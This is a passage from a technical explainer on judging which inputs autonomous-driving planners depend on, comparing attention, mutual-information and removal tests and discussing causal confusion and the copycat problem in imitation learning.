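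The recall and precision figures come from different settings for how sharp the drop must be, so the method can't achieve both at once. The high recall on simple roads comes mostly from selecting the car directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the planner may have learned this focus from the rule-based driver, which sets its speed by the object in front. When two slow cars blocked both lanes, attention selected only the one in the planner's lane. At one intersection, it selected a car ahead that was leaving and missed another that was crossing the planner's path.

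Earlier work on the original PlanT had given more support to attention as a measure of relevance. Its developers took the object with the most attention and let a rule-based driver steer using that object alone. If the driver avoided collisions, the object was useful for safe driving, but PlanT itself may have relied on something else.

The car ahead matters in some of these scenes but not in others. Mutual information averaged over a log would not show this difference, so an analyst would need to query the planner to score each scene.

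### Hiding road users from a planner

In *RDAR*, Bosio, Woelki and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of score at the robotaxi company Zoox, although they did not describe it as mutual information. They mainly aimed to train a network to select the road users that an existing, frozen planner needs as input. At each time step, the network scores every road user and passes only the top $k$ to the planner. Training rewards the network when the planner still drives well with the rest hidden.

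As a comparison, they used an attribution method from another 2025 paper. It runs the planner once with everyone visible and once with each road user missing, then computes the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two sets of action probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities with and without the road user, and $M$ is their average, the divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M).$$

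This is an interventional mutual information. If a fair coin decides whether the planner sees the road user, $M$ gives the overall probability of each action, and the formula is the mutual information between the coin and the action. If the planner brakes with probability 0.9 when it sees a pedestrian and 0.1 when it doesn't, the pedestrian scores 0.53 bits, the same as the traffic light in the red-light example. Because the coin is fair, the score doesn't depend on how rare the pedestrian is in the log.

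The table shows how the planner drove in 12,000 ten-second scenarios when it could see only ten road users at a time.

| Road users that the planner sees | Scenarios with a collision | Scenarios with a traffic-light violation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68% | 1.02% |
| Top ten by Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.75% | 0.96% |
| Top ten by the trained network | 0.77% | 0.92% |
| Nearest ten | 1.34% | 0.90% |
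| Random ten | 12.5% | 0.38% |

Showing the planner only the top ten road users by divergence led to about 8 more collisions than showing it all of them, a difference that could easily be chance. Showing it only the nearest ten led to about 79 more. This is good evidence that an interventional score can separate the road users a planner needs from the rest. It is weaker evidence about the order within the top ten, since the planner saw all ten.

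Computing the score takes one run of the planner for each road user, plus one with everyone visible, at every time step. Bosio and colleagues trained their network mainly to avoid these repeated runs, because the network scores all road users in a single pass.

### Causal confusion and copied actions

A policy that learns by imitating an expert can misidentify the cause of the expert's actions. In 2019 de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this *causal confusion*. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light with low error, without learning to detect pedestrians. When the network drives by itself, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may never start braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

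De Haan and colleagues recreated this problem in simulated control tasks and Atari games, including the racing game Enduro, by adding the previous action to the observation. Policies with this extra input earned less reward. To fix this, the researchers trained one network to work with many different subsets of the inputs, then chose among the subsets by consulting an expert or by running the policy and measuring its reward. This removal test judges inputs by how well the agent does without them. Two years earlier, the driving policy in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, which had 51 inputs, had shown a similar over-reliance on previous actions.

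Removing the previous action from the inputs doesn't always solve the problem, because a network can infer it from several recent observations. In 2020 Wen and others found that policies given such observations often learned to repeat the expert's last action, which they called the *copycat problem*. To prevent this, they trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation and the current action, and trained the policy to make this prediction as hard as possible. This reduces the conditional mutual information between the representation and the previous action, given the current action. The policies then performed better on a range of simulated robot tasks.

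The earlier traffic-light example shows whether mutual information would have exposed these faults. An expert brakes on red and accelerates on green, and the light changes about once every 300 time steps. One policy has learned to read the light and another to repeat the previous action. An analyst queries both on the expert's observations and gets these values, in bits:

| Measure | Light-reading policy: light | Light-reading policy: previous action | Copying policy: light | Copying policy: previous action |
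|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Interventional | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three measures rank the inputs correctly here, but the first two do so by only 0.03 bits, so estimation error in a real log could easily reverse their rankings. The interventional measure makes the fault obvious.

Measuring mutual information on a log of the copying policy's own driving would be misleading. If the policy only repeats its last action, its action is constant within a single drive, so every input scores 0 bits, including the previous action, which fully determines what it does.

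Wen's version of the problem is harder to detect because no single input contains the previous action. If the policy infers it from two successive positions, each position alone may have little mutual information with the action, as with the absolute positions of two cars. The analyst would have to suspect copying and change both positions together so that they imply a different previous action, without changing the rest of the scene.

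### Where removal tests go wrong

Removal tests, too, can miss relevant inputs, for instance when those inputs are redundant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car waiting to turn left while two others approach. If either approaching car disappears, the turning car still has to wait for the other. Removing one car at a time would therefore make both seem irrelevant.

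Their solution is to start with an empty road and add one object at a time. On an empty road, the turning car would go immediately, and adding either approaching car makes it wait. They used this method on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 10,000 simulated scenes at a junction without traffic lights. Each added car shifted the path planned for the next five seconds by between 0 and 10.4 metres. A car that cut across Autoware's route shifted it by 6.1 metres, while one that stopped to give way had no effect. An earlier human-annotated dataset labels a car like the one that gave way as relevant, perhaps because it looks like a potential danger.

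They then trained a model to predict these shifts without running the planner. Its typical error was 0.5 metres, and it explained 79% of the variation in the shifts. The model takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, whereas Autoware needs about 160 milliseconds to plan each new path.

Adding objects one at a time to an empty road misses synergy, where an object affects the plan only in combination with another. Suppose a planner is behind a slow car and would overtake if another car weren't in the left lane. The car in the left lane would not affect the plan on an otherwise empty road, but removing it from the full scene would change the plan. An analyst could therefore run both tests and count an object as relevant if either one changes the plan.

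Even using both tests can miss relevant objects. If two cars are in the left lane and either one is enough to prevent overtaking, removing one leaves the other in the way, and adding one to an empty road changes nothing. Shapley values would detect both cars because they consider every combination of objects. If the planner slows down exactly when the slow car and at least one car in the left lane are present, the slow car gets two thirds of the credit and each car in the left lane gets a sixth.

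Single-feature mutual information does better with redundant objects. In the left-turn example, suppose each approaching car is present half the time, independently of the other, and the turning car waits if at least one is present. Each then has about 0.31 bits of mutual information with the decision to wait. But a third car that always arrived with one of them and turned off before the junction would get the same score.

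Removal can also create scenes unlike any in the policy's training. Bosio and colleagues consider this a mild problem for road users, because real roads contain any number of them in any position. The problem is probably worse for road features, since a road with a missing section of lane is unusual. For a planner such as PlanT 2.0, which is sensitive to the order of the objects in its input list, deleting one object may change the output simply by moving the others up.

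Tests that measure only the next action or plan can miss later effects. If a planner is due to change lanes in three seconds, hiding a motorcycle in the next lane may make no difference now but cause a crash later. A policy with memory may also retain information about a road user that the analyst has just hidden. To catch these effects, the analyst has to keep the object hidden while the agent drives on.

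A change in the action also isn't necessarily a change for the worse. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that avoids an oncoming car by moving left by 0.12 in one case and 0.15 in another. The actions differ, but both keep the agent's car safe and earn the same reward. They propose judging inputs by their effect on the reward instead of the action.

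The result therefore depends on the reward. In the Zoox tests, the planner that saw ten random road users had about 18 times as many collisions as the planner that saw all of them, but fewer than half as many traffic-light violations. The planner that saw only ten would seem better if judged only by those violations.
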